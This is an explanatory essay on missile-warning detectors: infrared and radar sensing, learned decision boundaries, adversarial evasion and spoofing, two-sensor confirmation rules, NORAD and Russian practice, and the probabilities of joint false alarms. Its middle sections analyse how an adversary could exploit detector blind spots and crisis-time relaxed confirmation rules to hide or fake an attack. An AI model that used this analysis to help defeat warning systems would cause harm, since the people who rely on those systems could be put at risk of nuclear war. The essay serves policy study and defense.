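# Two-sensor confirmation, model ensembles and randomization as defenses for missile-warning detectors

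## Warning sensors, learned detectors and blind spots

A missile-warning system is a network of satellites, radars and command centers that alerts a government to incoming missiles within minutes. The first such networks date from the 1950s. According to The Star's *How the US tracks ballistic missile launches* (2024), they were first used to spot bomber formations, and the first missile sensors were enormous ground radars that scanned for missiles rising over the horizon. The United States and the Soviet Union added infrared satellites in the 1970s, according to a 2023 background paper by Nivedita Raju and Tytti Erästö for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Washington and Moscow still keep the option of launching their own missiles after a warning but before the incoming warheads land, so a false warning could start a nuclear war.

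The detector is the rule or model in the warning network that decides from measurements whether an attack is happening. Every detector makes mistakes, and its owners can plan for random ones. Predictable mistakes are worse, because an adversary who knows which inputs the detector gets wrong can make a real attack look harmless, or something harmless look like an attack.

### What the two sensors measure

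An infrared warning satellite detects the heat of a rocket's exhaust plume, which is bright against the cooler earth behind it and lasts only as long as the engine burns. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), a minute-by-minute timeline of a Russian attack, puts the burn at four to seven minutes for an intercontinental missile. Afterwards the warheads coast through space without a plume, leaving little for a sensor designed for plumes to detect. The satellite therefore provides only a few minutes of data on the position, brightness and motion of a bright spot. These data are good evidence of a large rocket but weaker evidence of a warhead, because a rocket carrying a weather satellite also makes a plume.

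Most American warning satellites are in geostationary orbit, 35,786 kilometers up, where they match the earth's rotation and watch the same wide area continuously. Other sensors are on satellites in highly elliptical orbits, which give a better view of the far north. The current generation is the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), and a successor program, Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared, is under way.

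A warning radar sends out radio pulses and times their echoes. The delay gives the distance to an object, the direction of the beam gives its bearing, and the shift in frequency gives its speed toward or away from the antenna. From a series of echoes, a computer can calculate the object's trajectory and likely point of impact. A cold, coasting warhead reflects radio waves as well as a burning rocket does, so the radar still works when the infrared sensor is no longer useful. But its pulses travel in nearly straight lines, so it can't detect an object until the object has climbed above the radar's horizon. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of American nuclear command systems, lists radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain that cover the short polar routes from Russia, and others in Massachusetts and California that cover the threat from submarines off the coasts.

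The satellite report therefore arrives before the radar report. In Blair's timeline, a satellite detects the plume about one minute after launch. By minute four, the warning teams must rate their confidence that a nuclear missile threatens North America as no, medium or high. A rating of medium or high brings the president to the phone. Ground radars don't pick up the missiles, by then in mid-flight, until minute ten to fifteen. The president has to choose a response by about minute seventeen if American land-based missiles are to leave their silos in time, and the first warheads land at minute twenty-seven to thirty. For some nine to fourteen minutes, then, the warning teams have an infrared report but no radar report.

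These figures are for an intercontinental missile on a normal path. Hays writes that such attacks allow fifteen to thirty minutes of warning, but that submarine-launched or hypersonic weapons may allow only a few.

### From data to verdict

In general terms, a warning system generates an alert when processed data exceed a preset threshold, for instance for heat or for a ballistic trajectory, according to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025). The invented example below illustrates this with two features.

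Suppose a detector receives two numbers for every hot spot, each on a scale from 0 to 10. One is brightness, *b*. The other is movement across the ground, *m*. The detector returns "attack" whenever

*b* + *m* ≥ 10

and "no attack" otherwise. A typical missile launch might score 8 for brightness and 7 for movement, a total of 15. A large forest fire might score 6 and 0. Sunlight glinting off high cloud might score 7 and 1. The rule gets all of them right. On a sheet of graph paper, with brightness along one axis and movement up the other, the rule is a straight line, and that line is the decision boundary: the dividing line between inputs the detector calls an attack and inputs it does not.

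The rule also has a blind spot, which is a set of inputs on which the detector is reliably wrong. A real missile with a dimmer engine and a slower climb might score 4 and 5, for a total of 9, and the detector would miss it. It would also miss every later missile with the same scores. This consistency distinguishes a blind spot from ordinary noise.

A learned detector gets its boundary from examples rather than a written rule. Engineers give a program a large collection of past measurements labeled with the right answers, and the program adjusts a model until its outputs match those labels. The resulting boundary is usually curved and runs through a space of hundreds or thousands of features, which makes it impossible to draw. It tends to be sensible near the training examples, but far from them its position is an accident of the fitting process. If the collection held no launches that were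 very dim and very fast, the model might classify a launch with scores of 2 and 9 as harmless, although the crude hand-written rule would have flagged its total of 11. Learned behavior is also harder to review. Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, point out that developers can examine the learning procedure but cannot scrutinize the behavior it produces as closely as they can a set of written rules.

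An adversary who knows the boundary can calculate how to cross it instead of guessing. The typical launch at 8 and 7, for example, lies five points above the line, and the shortest way across is to reduce each feature by slightly more than two and a half points. An adversary who doesn't know the line might put great effort into reducing brightness alone, stop before crossing it, and never learn how close it came. As long as the boundary stays fixed, whatever the adversary learns about it through theft, espionage or experiment remains true until the attack.

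Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, write that nuclear planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable, including deterministic ones, in which the same input always gives the same output. Hays describes a certification process meant to ensure that a warning satellite system performs exactly as intended. Those are good reasons to keep a detector fixed, but they conflict with security, because a thief with a copy of a fixed detector can also predict what it will do.

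### What an adversary would gain

Evasion means making a real attack look harmless to a detector. An attacker would use it to shorten the time the defender has to respond. If the infrared detector missed a launch completely, the first notice would come from the radars ten to fifteen minutes after launch, and on Blair's schedule the president would then have two to seven minutes to hear the news, take advice and decide. The delay would help a state planning to destroy missiles in their silos, or to kill the people who can order their launch. It would help less against submarines at sea, which do not need a quick decision to survive. Lowering the teams' assessment from high confidence to medium would not prevent the phone call, since either level triggers it, so the adversary would have to bring the assessment down to "no" for every missile that matters.

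Spoofing is the reverse, making something harmless look like an attack. Its use to a nuclear power is less obvious, because a convincing false attack would probably provoke a real one against whoever seems to have fired. A third party that wants two other states to fight has a clearer motive. A state might also spoof on a small scale to wear down its opponent's trust in the warning system, so that officers hesitate over a real attack, or to watch how the opponent's forces react. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a new president learns in a briefing that a launch order goes out in minutes and that nobody can countermand it afterwards if the alarm proves false.

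Even a brief spoof could do damage. Nothing would contradict a false plume until the radars should have detected something, and Hays says that SBIRS indications alone might be enough to wake the president. In a crisis, nine minutes of alarm could set bombers and submarines moving, which the other side would notice.

### What the attacker has to know

Adversarial examples are inputs built to exploit a model's boundary. Avin and Amadae define them as malicious inputs that reliably cause a trained model to produce the wrong behavior, such as misclassifying an object in an image. In 2019 they reported that several years of heavy research had produced no robust solution. In January 2026, Hays still listed vulnerability to adversarial deception among the risks of bringing AI into nuclear command, though this is an expert's judgment about policy rather than a measurement. The experiments that established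 the idea mostly used images, so applying their results to rocket plumes is an inference. Someone editing a digital picture can change any pixel, but an attacker facing a warning satellite has to change the heat and motion of an actual rocket, or else break into the data on their way to the detector, which is a different kind of operation.

What such an attacker can do depends on how much it knows about the model. In the white-box case, the attacker has the model and can calculate which change will move an input across the decision boundary. In the black-box case, the attacker can only submit inputs and see how the model classifies them. Avin and Amadae draw a similar distinction for ordinary software flaws, between an intruder who has the source code and one who can only try inputs and read outputs.

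A foreign state facing an American warning detector would probably have less than black-box access. Every missile it tests passes under the satellites, so each test is in effect an input to the detector, but the state learns the output only when officials announce or leak it.

An input built to fool one model also tends to fool others, an effect called transfer. Two models that learned the same task from similar data often make similar mistakes. An attacker without access to the real detector can therefore train a stand-in on its own data, take its time searching for the stand-in's blind spots, and hope that the real detector shares them. A state with its own rockets and infrared satellites has plenty of suitable data. Whether several models are better than one depends a good deal on how often blind spots are shared, which has to be tested empirically.

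An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense it faces. A defense may stop every attack designed against an unprotected model and still fail at once against an attacker who knows about the defense and plans around it. The adversary of a nuclear warning system is a state with an intelligence service and years to prepare, so only tests with adaptive attacks give much evidence of how well a defense would work.

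### The public record on machine learning in US warning

The detection algorithms in service are secret, so outsiders cannot say which features they use, where their thresholds lie, or whether any of their decision boundaries were learned from data. Readers of the public record can still partly distinguish what the military uses from what it is researching and what it has said it intends to do.

Hays writes that the first missile-warning radars already used automated signal processing to filter cluttered echoes, and that by the 1970s the early infrared satellites used automated signature recognition to pick missile plumes out of the background. Mishra and Reiner state that missile early-warning systems use rule-based AI to identify a launch and its trajectory, and that human operators then validate the result. "Rule-based" here means closer to the *b* + *m* rule than to a neural network.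 The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which warns the United States and Canada of air and missile attack, has the clearest public example of newer methods in use, a system called Pathfinder. Drawing on press coverage from 2021, Mishra and Reiner write that Pathfinder fuses data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture, and that operators assess threats faster as a result. Giving operators a common picture is a different task from deciding whether a particular hot spot is a missile attack.

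Hays reports that the military is exploring AI to combine sensors and to tell real threats from false positives such as space debris or solar reflections. The Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that discriminate between missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings, but neither effort amounts to a learned detector in operational use.

Official US statements have become much more favorable to using AI in nuclear command. Mishra and Reiner note that the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review contained no direct mention of AI. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate that his command would use AI and machine learning "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", with a human in the loop for every action critical to a presidential decision on nuclear use. Congress had already declared, in the fiscal 2025 defense authorization act,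 that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards. According to Hays, as of January 2026 the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision nodes of nuclear command.

Saltini and colleagues go further and call it highly likely that the integration of cutting-edge AI is already under way. They acknowledge inferring this from unclassified hints, which provide little evidence about missile warning. The main hints are agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the Department of Energy and its nuclear weapons laboratories to test language models. These agreements show official interest in AI on nuclear subjects but reveal almost nothing about the software that reads a warning satellite's data.

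The uncertainty matters less for blind spots than it might seem, because an adversary can discover the boundary set by a hand-written threshold just as it can discover a learned model's. But a learned model's boundary has an irregular shape that its builders cannot fully inspect, and there is a body of research on how to exploit it.

The United States already uses dual phenomenology as one defense, seeking confirmation from two sensor types that rely on different physics so that an adversary has to deceive both. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes it as part of the US attack-assessment system. An ensemble combines the outputs of several models by averaging or voting, in the hope that an input in one model's blind spot lies outside the others'. Choosing detectors at random for each decision, or replacing and altering them over time, denies the adversary a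 fixed boundary to study.

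## The United States practice of confirming by infrared and radar

The US military seeks a second kind of sensor mainly to guard against error. Hays writes that dual phenomenology is meant to reduce false positives and make decision-makers as confident as possible. False positives usually come from things like sunlight, aurora and faulty equipment, which do not study the detector and adjust to it as an adversary does. Using the practice against an adversary who looks for blind spots therefore extends its original purpose, and a good record against accidents is only weak evidence that the extension works. To test it, one must first know what the practice requires, and public accounts differ on this more than the single phrase "dual phenomenology" suggests.

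### From a plume to an assessment

Instruction 534-16, a 111-page manual on missile warning and the detection of nuclear explosions, gives a detailed official account. US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, issued it in September 2011 and released a redacted copy in November 2018, after the Nautilus Institute requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. The institute's director, Peter Hayes (not the Peter Hays cited above), examines it in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (2026). He warns that a later instruction may have superseded it and that newer equipment may have replaced much of what it describes, though he thinks the basic design still holds. US Space Command has since inherited at least some of Strategic Command's missile-warning functions, according to an opening statement at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing.

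The instruction divides warning into detection, discrimination and notification. Suppose a satellite picks up a hot, moving spot over Siberia. Detection means identifying the spot as a missile launch against a background of aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites. If the spot has the characteristics of a launch, the sensor system or its operator can notify the command centers.

Discrimination means working out whether the launch threatens the United States or its interests, using features such as its location and direction of travel. Threats include missiles that could endanger North America, the waters within 100 nautical miles of its coast, Hawaii, US forces or allies. Planned American and Canadian launches have their own category. Notification means sending the results to command centers by computer link or voice, including who launched what, when and from where.

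One sensor is enough to start this sequence. Strategic Command also accepted that some reports would be wrong. According to the instruction, how well the system performs each role depends on how many anomalous reports its operators will tolerate. They can adjust that balance but cannot eliminate the possibility of such reports. The invented rule *b* + *m* ≥ 10 involves the same tradeoff. Lowering the threshold to 8 would catch the dim missile that scored 9, but the sunlit cloud, which scored 8, would then trigger a false alarm.

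The infrared data go to a control station at Buckley in Colorado, where crews combine them into event reports. Each report travels over several communication paths at once, including a fast one for everyday use and a slower one built to survive an attack. Software at the receiving end discards the duplicates so that the system does not process one report twice. Any method that relies on counting independent sources needs this step.

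A NORAD team called the Missile and Space Domain correlates the event with other information and advises NORAD's commander, who assesses whether North America is under attack. If the responsible command can't make an assessment, Strategic Command takes over.

The instruction defines "warning coverage" as the system's capability to provide dual phenomenology detection of launches from land and from submarines. It grades infrared and radar separately by how much of a defined threat area each covers: red for less than 25 percent, yellow for 25 to 74.9 percent, and green for 75 percent or more. These grades are coarse enough that both would be green if infrared and radar each missed a different quarter of the area, leaving only half covered by both.

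Warning coverage also describes what the sensors could do on a given day. It does not specify what evidence the commander must have before calling an event an attack. Hayes interprets the whole procedure as an attempt to ensure that only corroborated events lead to nuclear alerts. That may well have been the intention, but the definition shows only that Strategic Command tracks whether corroboration would be available.

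The two reports are also not fully independent in practice. Space Command told the House Armed Services Committee that its infrared satellites provide the first alert of a launch, which then cues other sensors, including warning sensors on the ground. Cueing helps a radar crew find a missile sooner, but the crew is then looking where the satellite pointed and already expects to find something. The radar's measurement is still physically independent because it detects echoes rather than heat, but the crew's interpretation of a marginal echo may not be.

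### The conference ladder

Officers assess a report in a series of conferences over secure links, bringing in more senior people as the evidence becomes firmer. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) give the clearest public description of what moves an event from one conference to the next, in the supplement to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*. They modeled how a false warning could lead to war, and assumed that the procedures they describe had been in use since about 1975.

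The lowest level is the missile display conference. From 1977 to 1983 the United States held between 43 and 255 of these a year. The model uses a range of one to six minutes for the average time needed to resolve one, with three and a half minutes as the most likely value.

An event usually moves up to a threat assessment conference when one detector system, normally the infrared satellites, indicates a launch and a different system, a ground radar, confirms it. In the same years there were either zero or two threat assessment conferences annually. Barrett and colleagues take their description of the next step from a 1985 thesis by Barbara Marsh at the Naval Postgraduate School. NORAD reports high confidence if more than one radar system confirms the launch, and low confidence otherwise. In normal times only a high-confidence report leads to a missile attack conference, in which the president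 decides whether to launch in response. As of 2013, Barrett and colleagues knew of no missile attack conference in the United States.

On this account, agreement between infrared and radar raises an event to the second level, and the third level also requires a second radar. Some part of the process clearly filters out error, since dozens or hundreds of display conferences a year produced at most two threat assessments. But these figures come from events that nobody had designed to reach a higher level, and a spoofer who knew the conditions for each level would try to meet them.

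The conditions may also have changed. The 2011 instruction refers to a National Event conference and a National Threat conference. Hays, writing in 2026, still describes missile attack conferences, followed by execution conferences that oversee the sending of orders. No public source shows whether the new names came with new thresholds.

### Two sources out of three

Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, described a different test in his 1993 book *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War*. As Barrett and colleagues quote him, NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and positive indications from any two justified a high-confidence assessment. Strategic intelligence means evidence that an attack may be coming, such as an adversary dispersing its nuclear forces, and it doesn't have to include measurements of a missile in flight.

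When the satellites and exactly one radar report a launch, Blair's test yields high confidence and Marsh's yields low confidence. The tests also differ on whether intelligence can replace a sensor. Both are accounts of Cold War practice by people outside NORAD's current chain of command, and the text of the rule is not public, so it can't be used to check which account is closer.

If Blair was right, dual phenomenology never strictly required two sensors. A satellite report plus alarming intelligence would have been enough, although intelligence about a government's intentions can't confirm that a particular hot spot is a missile. This would help explain why the warning teams in his later timeline can report high confidence well before any radar detects an intercontinental missile. Their rating can't depend on radar, but it could depend on intelligence, or the teams may have been using some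 other rule by 2019.

The formula becomes much weaker in a crisis, because intelligence already points toward an attack. One of the three inputs is therefore positive before any sensor has reported, and a single sensor report supplies the second positive input needed. Blair wrote that in a period of high tension, NORAD needed a positive indication from only one tactical sensor system, meaning one that detects the attack itself, to reach high confidence.

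He added a further relaxation. NORAD worried that an unexplained sensor outage might be caused by sabotage or jamming, and in a nuclear crisis it was prepared to count such an outage as an indication of attack. Taken literally, the two rules together would have allowed a high-confidence assessment based on worrying intelligence and one sensor outage, even if no sensor had detected a missile.

In their model, Barrett and colleagues treated any display conference that remained unresolved during a crisis as a serious indication of attack. They justified this partly by noting that display conferences and sensor outages occurred at similar rates and lasted for similar times. This modeling choice is not evidence that NORAD treated unresolved conferences the same way.

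There is a reasonable argument for relaxing the rule. Barrett and colleagues compare strategic intelligence to a Bayesian prior, the probability a person assigns to something before seeing new evidence. If an attack really is more likely, less sensor evidence is needed to reach the same confidence. The argument works well when false signals are accidents such as solar glare, because these are no more common in a crisis than at other times.

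Blair's formula works badly against someone who can choose when to act. In calm periods it amounts to a both-sensors rule, which requires reports from both sensor types to declare an attack. In a crisis it becomes an either-sensor rule, which requires a report from only one. A third party hoping to start a war between two nuclear powers could wait for a crisis, when it would need to deceive one sensor instead of two. It might not need to deceive any if disabling one had the same effect.

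The reported relaxation in a crisis makes a real attack harder to hide, because disabling a satellite would then provide evidence of an attack instead of removing it. It also makes an attack easier to spoof, at the moment when leaders are most ready to believe a false one. Whether NORAD still works this way is not publicly known.

### How binding the practice is

Hays calls dual phenomenology a requirement, but the Congressional Research Service describes it as a process used in making an assessment and does not say that both sources must be positive. "Requirement" could refer to NORAD's confidence rating, the assumptions behind a war plan, or a legal limit on the president, and the evidence for each is quite different.

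The best evidence concerns the confidence rating. Marsh and Blair both say that high confidence requires a second source, though they disagree about what qualifies. But in Blair's 2019 timeline, a medium rating also triggers the call to the president. In an intercontinental attack, the president could therefore be on the phone for several minutes before any radar could confirm or contradict the satellites.

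War plans are harder to interpret. The United States has had an option to launch its land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them since the late 1970s, according to the National Security Archive (2019), which collects and publishes declassified government records. Sources define the terms for such a launch differently. Hays uses "launch under attack" for a launch after the first nuclear explosions, and "launch on tactical warning" for one that follows unambiguous confirmation of a large attack. During the Cold War, though, the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined "launch on warning" and "launch under attack" identically, as a launch between the detection of an attack and the arrival of the first warhead.

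Blair saw a practical difference between them because some senior commanders had advance authority to use nuclear weapons but, in his account, would have had to wait until an attack was confirmed. It is unclear from the Archive's summary of his view whether confirmation meant a radar report.

On Blair's timeline, the radars report shortly before the president has to choose, so a plan can barely accommodate both infrared and radar reports. Planners would naturally expect both, but designing an option around that expectation doesn't forbid using the option when only one sensor has reported.

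In 1979 William Odom, a military officer on the White House national security staff, argued that warning systems could not reliably establish that American missiles were under attack, and advised canceling the option to launch on warning. His superiors kept it. President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 13 later stated that the United States would not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but that Soviet planners should remain uncertain about how it would respond. Hays writes that deliberate ambiguity is still part of American policy. This may be one reason why no precise two-sensor rule is public. If an attacker knew that the United States would launch only after infrared and radar agreed, they would also know that disabling either one might prevent a prompt response.

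The evidence is weakest for a legal requirement that two sensors confirm an attack before the president can order a launch. Hays describes the president as the sole authority over the use of nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service's primer covers much recent legislation on nuclear command but mentions no statute with such a requirement. The practice governs what the warning system reports to the president and with how much confidence. On the public evidence, a president who had only an infrared report and believed it could still order a launch.

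### Theater warning

The same satellites also warn American commanders overseas of missiles fired within a theater, a regional area of military operations. These missiles may land only minutes after launch. The instruction calls the approach to them "assured" warning. Hayes explains that this approach puts the fastest possible report ahead of an unambiguous one and accepts more false reports in exchange for speed. For strategic warning, by contrast, the instruction allows "little room for error".

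An operator who detects a launch immediately opens a voice conference and reports whether there is one missile or several and which country they appear to come from. The Missile Warning Center then determines whether the report is true. In the meantime, it passes on a worst case and identifies anything it knows to be false. If the report was wrong, the operator's unit sends a cancellation. Failing to release a report on an event that met the criteria counts as a "mission failure". These warnings are mainly used for passive defense, such as getting people under cover, so a false alarm does far less harm than it would in a decision about nuclear retaliation.

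Two of the safeguards resemble dual phenomenology but serve different purposes. The first requires an operator in peacetime to take two separate actions to release a message, such as pressing the release button twice. This guards against an accidental press but not a bad measurement, and a site commander can reduce the requirement to one action in a crisis. The second is stereo coverage, in which two infrared sensors observe the same area from different angles. The instruction requires complete stereo coverage before an area can have a green status for theater warning. Stereo viewing gives a better estimate of position and trajectory, and it could expose a fault in one satellite. But both sensors measure heat, so an adversary who built a convincing false plume might fool both.

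The theater system is formally separate from the strategic one, but Hayes points out that they share satellites and ground stations, so a fault in the shared part can affect both. Sharing may also help an adversary learn about the strategic detector, because theater reports go to many more recipients, in more places, than strategic assessments do, and the system's response to a particular launch could leak from any of them. How much a leak would reveal depends on how much processing the two systems share, which can't be determined from the redacted instruction.

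### Russian practice

Russia also has infrared satellites and ground radars. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, describes them as two echelons, with the satellites covering a missile's launch and powered flight and the radars covering the last part of its path. The arrangement looks much like the American one, but Russian designers relied more heavily on automation. They planned a visual channel for operators to evaluate satellite data themselves, but later removed it, arguing that highly trained specialists had written and repeatedly checked the algorithm, while an operator had less training and could be swayed by emotion.

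The system changes the reported threat level automatically, but the operator can use a separate channel to argue that a warning is mistaken and that the system should not pass it on. Ryabikhin, who served in the Soviet air force, writes that designers cannot foresee every natural event or provocation and build it into an algorithm. Automatic threat levels are attractive to an adversary because whatever it learns about the algorithm applies directly to the resulting warning.

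Russian practice also differs in what radar can do alone. According to *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a book edited by the analyst Pavel Podvig and quoted by Barrett and colleagues, the system can transmit a missile-attack signal using only radar data. The criteria for identifying a target may then be somewhat stricter, and the tracking time somewhat longer, than when satellites detect the launch directly. Additional radar data thus substitutes for a satellite report. This protects against a random bad echo, which is unlikely to last, but gives less protection against a deception that can continue for as long as the radar tracks it.

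The book also describes a relaxation in crises like the one Blair reported for NORAD. If Russian forces went on high alert, the command system would probably switch to a combat mode in which the satellite signal might matter less than usual in activating the leadership's communication network for nuclear orders.

Russia had to rely almost entirely on radar for missile warning for part of the last decade. According to Ryabikhin, who cites the newspaper *Kommersant*, Russia had three old warning satellites left at the end of 2014; one had malfunctioned, and the other two provided only a few hours of coverage a day. Russia has since launched replacements. Ryabikhin played down the gap in coverage, arguing that satellites detect a launch only about a minute earlier than radars do. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the much longer interval in Blair's American timeline. It is more plausible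 for a missile fired from a submarine close to the Russian coast, where a radar might detect it soon after launch. For missiles fired from the American Midwest, Russian leaders would lose much more than a minute of warning without the satellites, and an adversary would have to deceive only the radars.

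## What agreement between two sensors does to false alarms and missed attacks

Russian officers who had only radar data could not check it against a second kind of sensor. A first estimate from simple probability suggests that such a check helps a great deal, as long as the two sensors rarely make a mistake on the same event. The only evidence of how often both are wrong together is the thin public record of past false alarms.

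### The two rules in numbers

In an invented example, an infrared sensor reports a real attack with probability 0.95, and a radar does so with probability 0.90. When a harmless event occurs, such as a glint of sunlight or a passing piece of debris, the infrared sensor reports an attack with probability 0.01 and the radar with probability 0.001. We assume for now that the errors are independent, so a mistake by one sensor does not change the probability of a mistake by the other.

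Under the both-sensors rule, the system detects an attack only if both sensors do, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. A false alarm requires both sensors to be wrong about the same event, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, or one event in 100,000.

Under the either-sensor rule, the system misses an attack only if both sensors miss it. The probability of that is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so the detection rate is 0.995. A harmless event raises no alarm only if neither sensor errs, which has probability 0.99 × 0.999 ≈ 0.989, so the false-alarm rate is about 0.011.

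| What counts as an attack | Attacks detected | Attacks missed | False alarms per harmless event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared report alone | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Radar report alone | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| Reports from both sensors | 0.855 | 0.145 | 0.00001 |
| A report from either sensor | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.011 |

The both-sensors rule misses more attacks than the weaker sensor would alone, and the either-sensor rule produces more false alarms than the noisier sensor would alone. Different numbers would change the size of these effects but not their direction. With 2,500 harmless events a year, the either-sensor rule would produce a false alarm about every two weeks, and the both-sensors rule would produce one about every forty years.

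A "miss" under the both-sensors rule usually means that one sensor has reported an attack and the other hasn't. The warning teams would still have that report and could pass it up the conference ladder with a lower rating.

Waiting for a second sensor to agree takes time, and a detection that comes too late can be as bad as a miss. Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, put the first satellite report at about two minutes after launch and the second sensor's at five and a half to nine and a half minutes. For an intercontinental missile with a thirty-minute flight, this left the president fourteen to twenty-one minutes to decide, depending also on whether a launch order took three or six minutes to carry out. For a submarine-launched missile with a twelve-minute flight, the president had three minutes in the best of her four cases and none in the other three. She concluded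 that if no second detection came within nine minutes of such a launch, the president might have to decide based on a low-confidence assessment. In Blair's later timeline, the radars report an intercontinental attack at minute ten to fifteen, so waiting for them would leave even less time to decide.

### When both sensors err together

The figure of one false alarm in 100,000 events depends entirely on independence. Statisticians measure departures from it with a correlation coefficient, ρ, which is zero when the two errors are unrelated and rises as they tend to fall on the same event. If the error rates are p₁ and p₂, the probability that both sensors err is

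P(both) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In the example, the first term is 0.00001 and the square root is about 0.00314. Suppose ρ is 0.05, a correlation so weak that it would be hard to notice in most data. The second term is then about 0.000157, which raises the joint false-alarm rate roughly seventeenfold, from 0.00001 to 0.000167. At 2,500 events a year, the wait for a double false alarm falls from forty years to less than two and a half.

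The increase is so large because independent errors very rarely coincide, so even a very uncommon shared cause will produce more joint false alarms than chance does. In the example, ρ would be 0.05 if about one harmless event in 6,400 fooled both sensors at once. Reducing the random noise in each sensor would not prevent those false alarms.

Correlation can raise the joint false-alarm rate only to 0.001, because the two sensors can't err together more often than the more reliable one errs. The rate reaches that limit when ρ is about 0.31. At that point an infrared false alarm accompanies every radar false alarm, so adding the satellite gives no more protection against false alarms than the radar alone.

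Correlation between misses has less effect on the both-sensors rule. With the same ρ of 0.05, its detection rate rises slightly, from 0.855 to 0.858. But the either-sensor rule's miss rate rises from 0.005 to 0.0083, an increase of about two-thirds. Correlation thus weakens the both-sensors rule's protection against false alarms and the either-sensor rule's protection against missed attacks.

### The jump in a crisis

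Blair's two-out-of-three formula normally requires both sensors to report an attack. In a crisis, strategic intelligence already counts as positive, so either sensor is enough. In the example, this switch raises the false-alarm rate about 1,100-fold, from 0.00001 to about 0.011, and lowers the share of attacks missed from 14.5 percent to 0.5 percent.

If the sensors' errors have a correlation of 0.05, the increase is only about 65-fold. The ratio is smaller only because the false-alarm rate in calm times is higher, so it is not an improvement.

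The argument for relaxing the both-sensors rule in a crisis is that attacks are more likely then. In the example, a verdict of attack under that rule is 85,500 times as probable when the event is an attack as when it is harmless (0.855 divided by 0.00001). Under the either-sensor rule, it is only about 90 times as probable. For an either-sensor verdict in a crisis to be as trustworthy as a both-sensors verdict on an ordinary day, the odds that an event is an attack, before any sensor reports, would have to be more than 900 times as high. A severe crisis might raise them that much, since they are tiny on an ordinary day, but nobody can measure the odds in either situation.

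### Spoofing takes two successes, evasion one

All of these rates describe accidental errors, but an adversary chooses which sensor to attack. Under the both-sensors rule, a spoofer has to produce false reports from both infrared and radar, while an evader who only wants to prevent confirmation needs to defeat only one of them.

Suppose an adversary has an even chance of fooling each sensor, and the two attempts are independent. Under the both-sensors rule, spoofing succeeds 25 percent of the time. An evader who tries to hide an attack from both sensors succeeds 75 percent of the time, because fooling either one blocks confirmation. Under the either-sensor rule, spoofing succeeds 75 percent of the time and evasion 25 percent. An evader who can attack only one sensor would pick the easier one, so the both-sensors rule protects against evasion only about as well as the weaker sensor does.

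An attacker gains less by preventing confirmation than by hiding an attack, because the other sensor still reports. On Blair's timeline, a medium rating is enough to bring the president to the phone. Preventing confirmation still causes doubt and delay, which matter most when the president has only a few minutes. To hide an attack completely from the warning teams, the attacker must defeat both sensors, so the asymmetry is worst if leaders require confirmation before acting.

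With two sensors, a rule that counts reports can make either spoofing or evasion harder, but not both. A third sensor that works on a different physical principle would help. Suppose an adversary has an independent 10 percent chance of spoofing each sensor and the same chance of suppressing its report. If both sensors must agree, spoofing succeeds 1 percent of the time and the adversary can block confirmation of a real attack 19 percent of the time. Requiring reports from two of three sensors would make both figures 2.8 percent. Strategic intelligence, the third input in Blair's formula, is no substitute for such a sensor.

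These products also assume that the adversary has to fool the sensors separately. A spoofer who launches a real rocket produces a real plume and radar echo at once. Barrett notes in the RAND paper *False Alarms, True Dangers* that dual phenomenology can't screen out events that would look like a genuine launch to both satellites and radar. His examples include the spread of ballistic missiles to more countries and American long-range missiles rebuilt to carry conventional warheads. He also says terrorists might launch a non-nuclear rocket to fool the system. Both sensors would report such an event with a probability close to 0.855, the detection rate for a real attack, because they are working properly.

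### What the conference counts can show

Marsh obtained yearly figures from NORAD for the conferences at which officers assessed warning reports.

| Year | Routine display conferences | Conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
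| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

The conferences on possible threats are the missile display conferences, the lowest level of conference. Their number rose about sixfold in six years, which Marsh attributes to more sensitive sensors that needed calibration, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference. Most of the events behind these figures were not errors, so the figures don't directly give a false-alarm rate.

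The six threat assessment conferences are more informative, though accounts of them conflict. Barrett and colleagues write that such a conference usually follows when radar confirms a satellite report. Marsh, one of their sources, writes that none of the six had confirmation, and that each time the sensor site replied that its own display showed no launch. Barrett and colleagues also attribute to Marsh a higher threshold for high confidence than she gives. She writes that NORAD reports high confidence when more than one family of sensors confirms the threat, so satellites and a single radar are enough, which agrees with Blair.

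Marsh's description doesn't fit every case either. On October 3, 1979, the alarm came from the radar site itself. A radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon registered a space object as a submarine-launched missile, and a threat assessment conference followed, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*.

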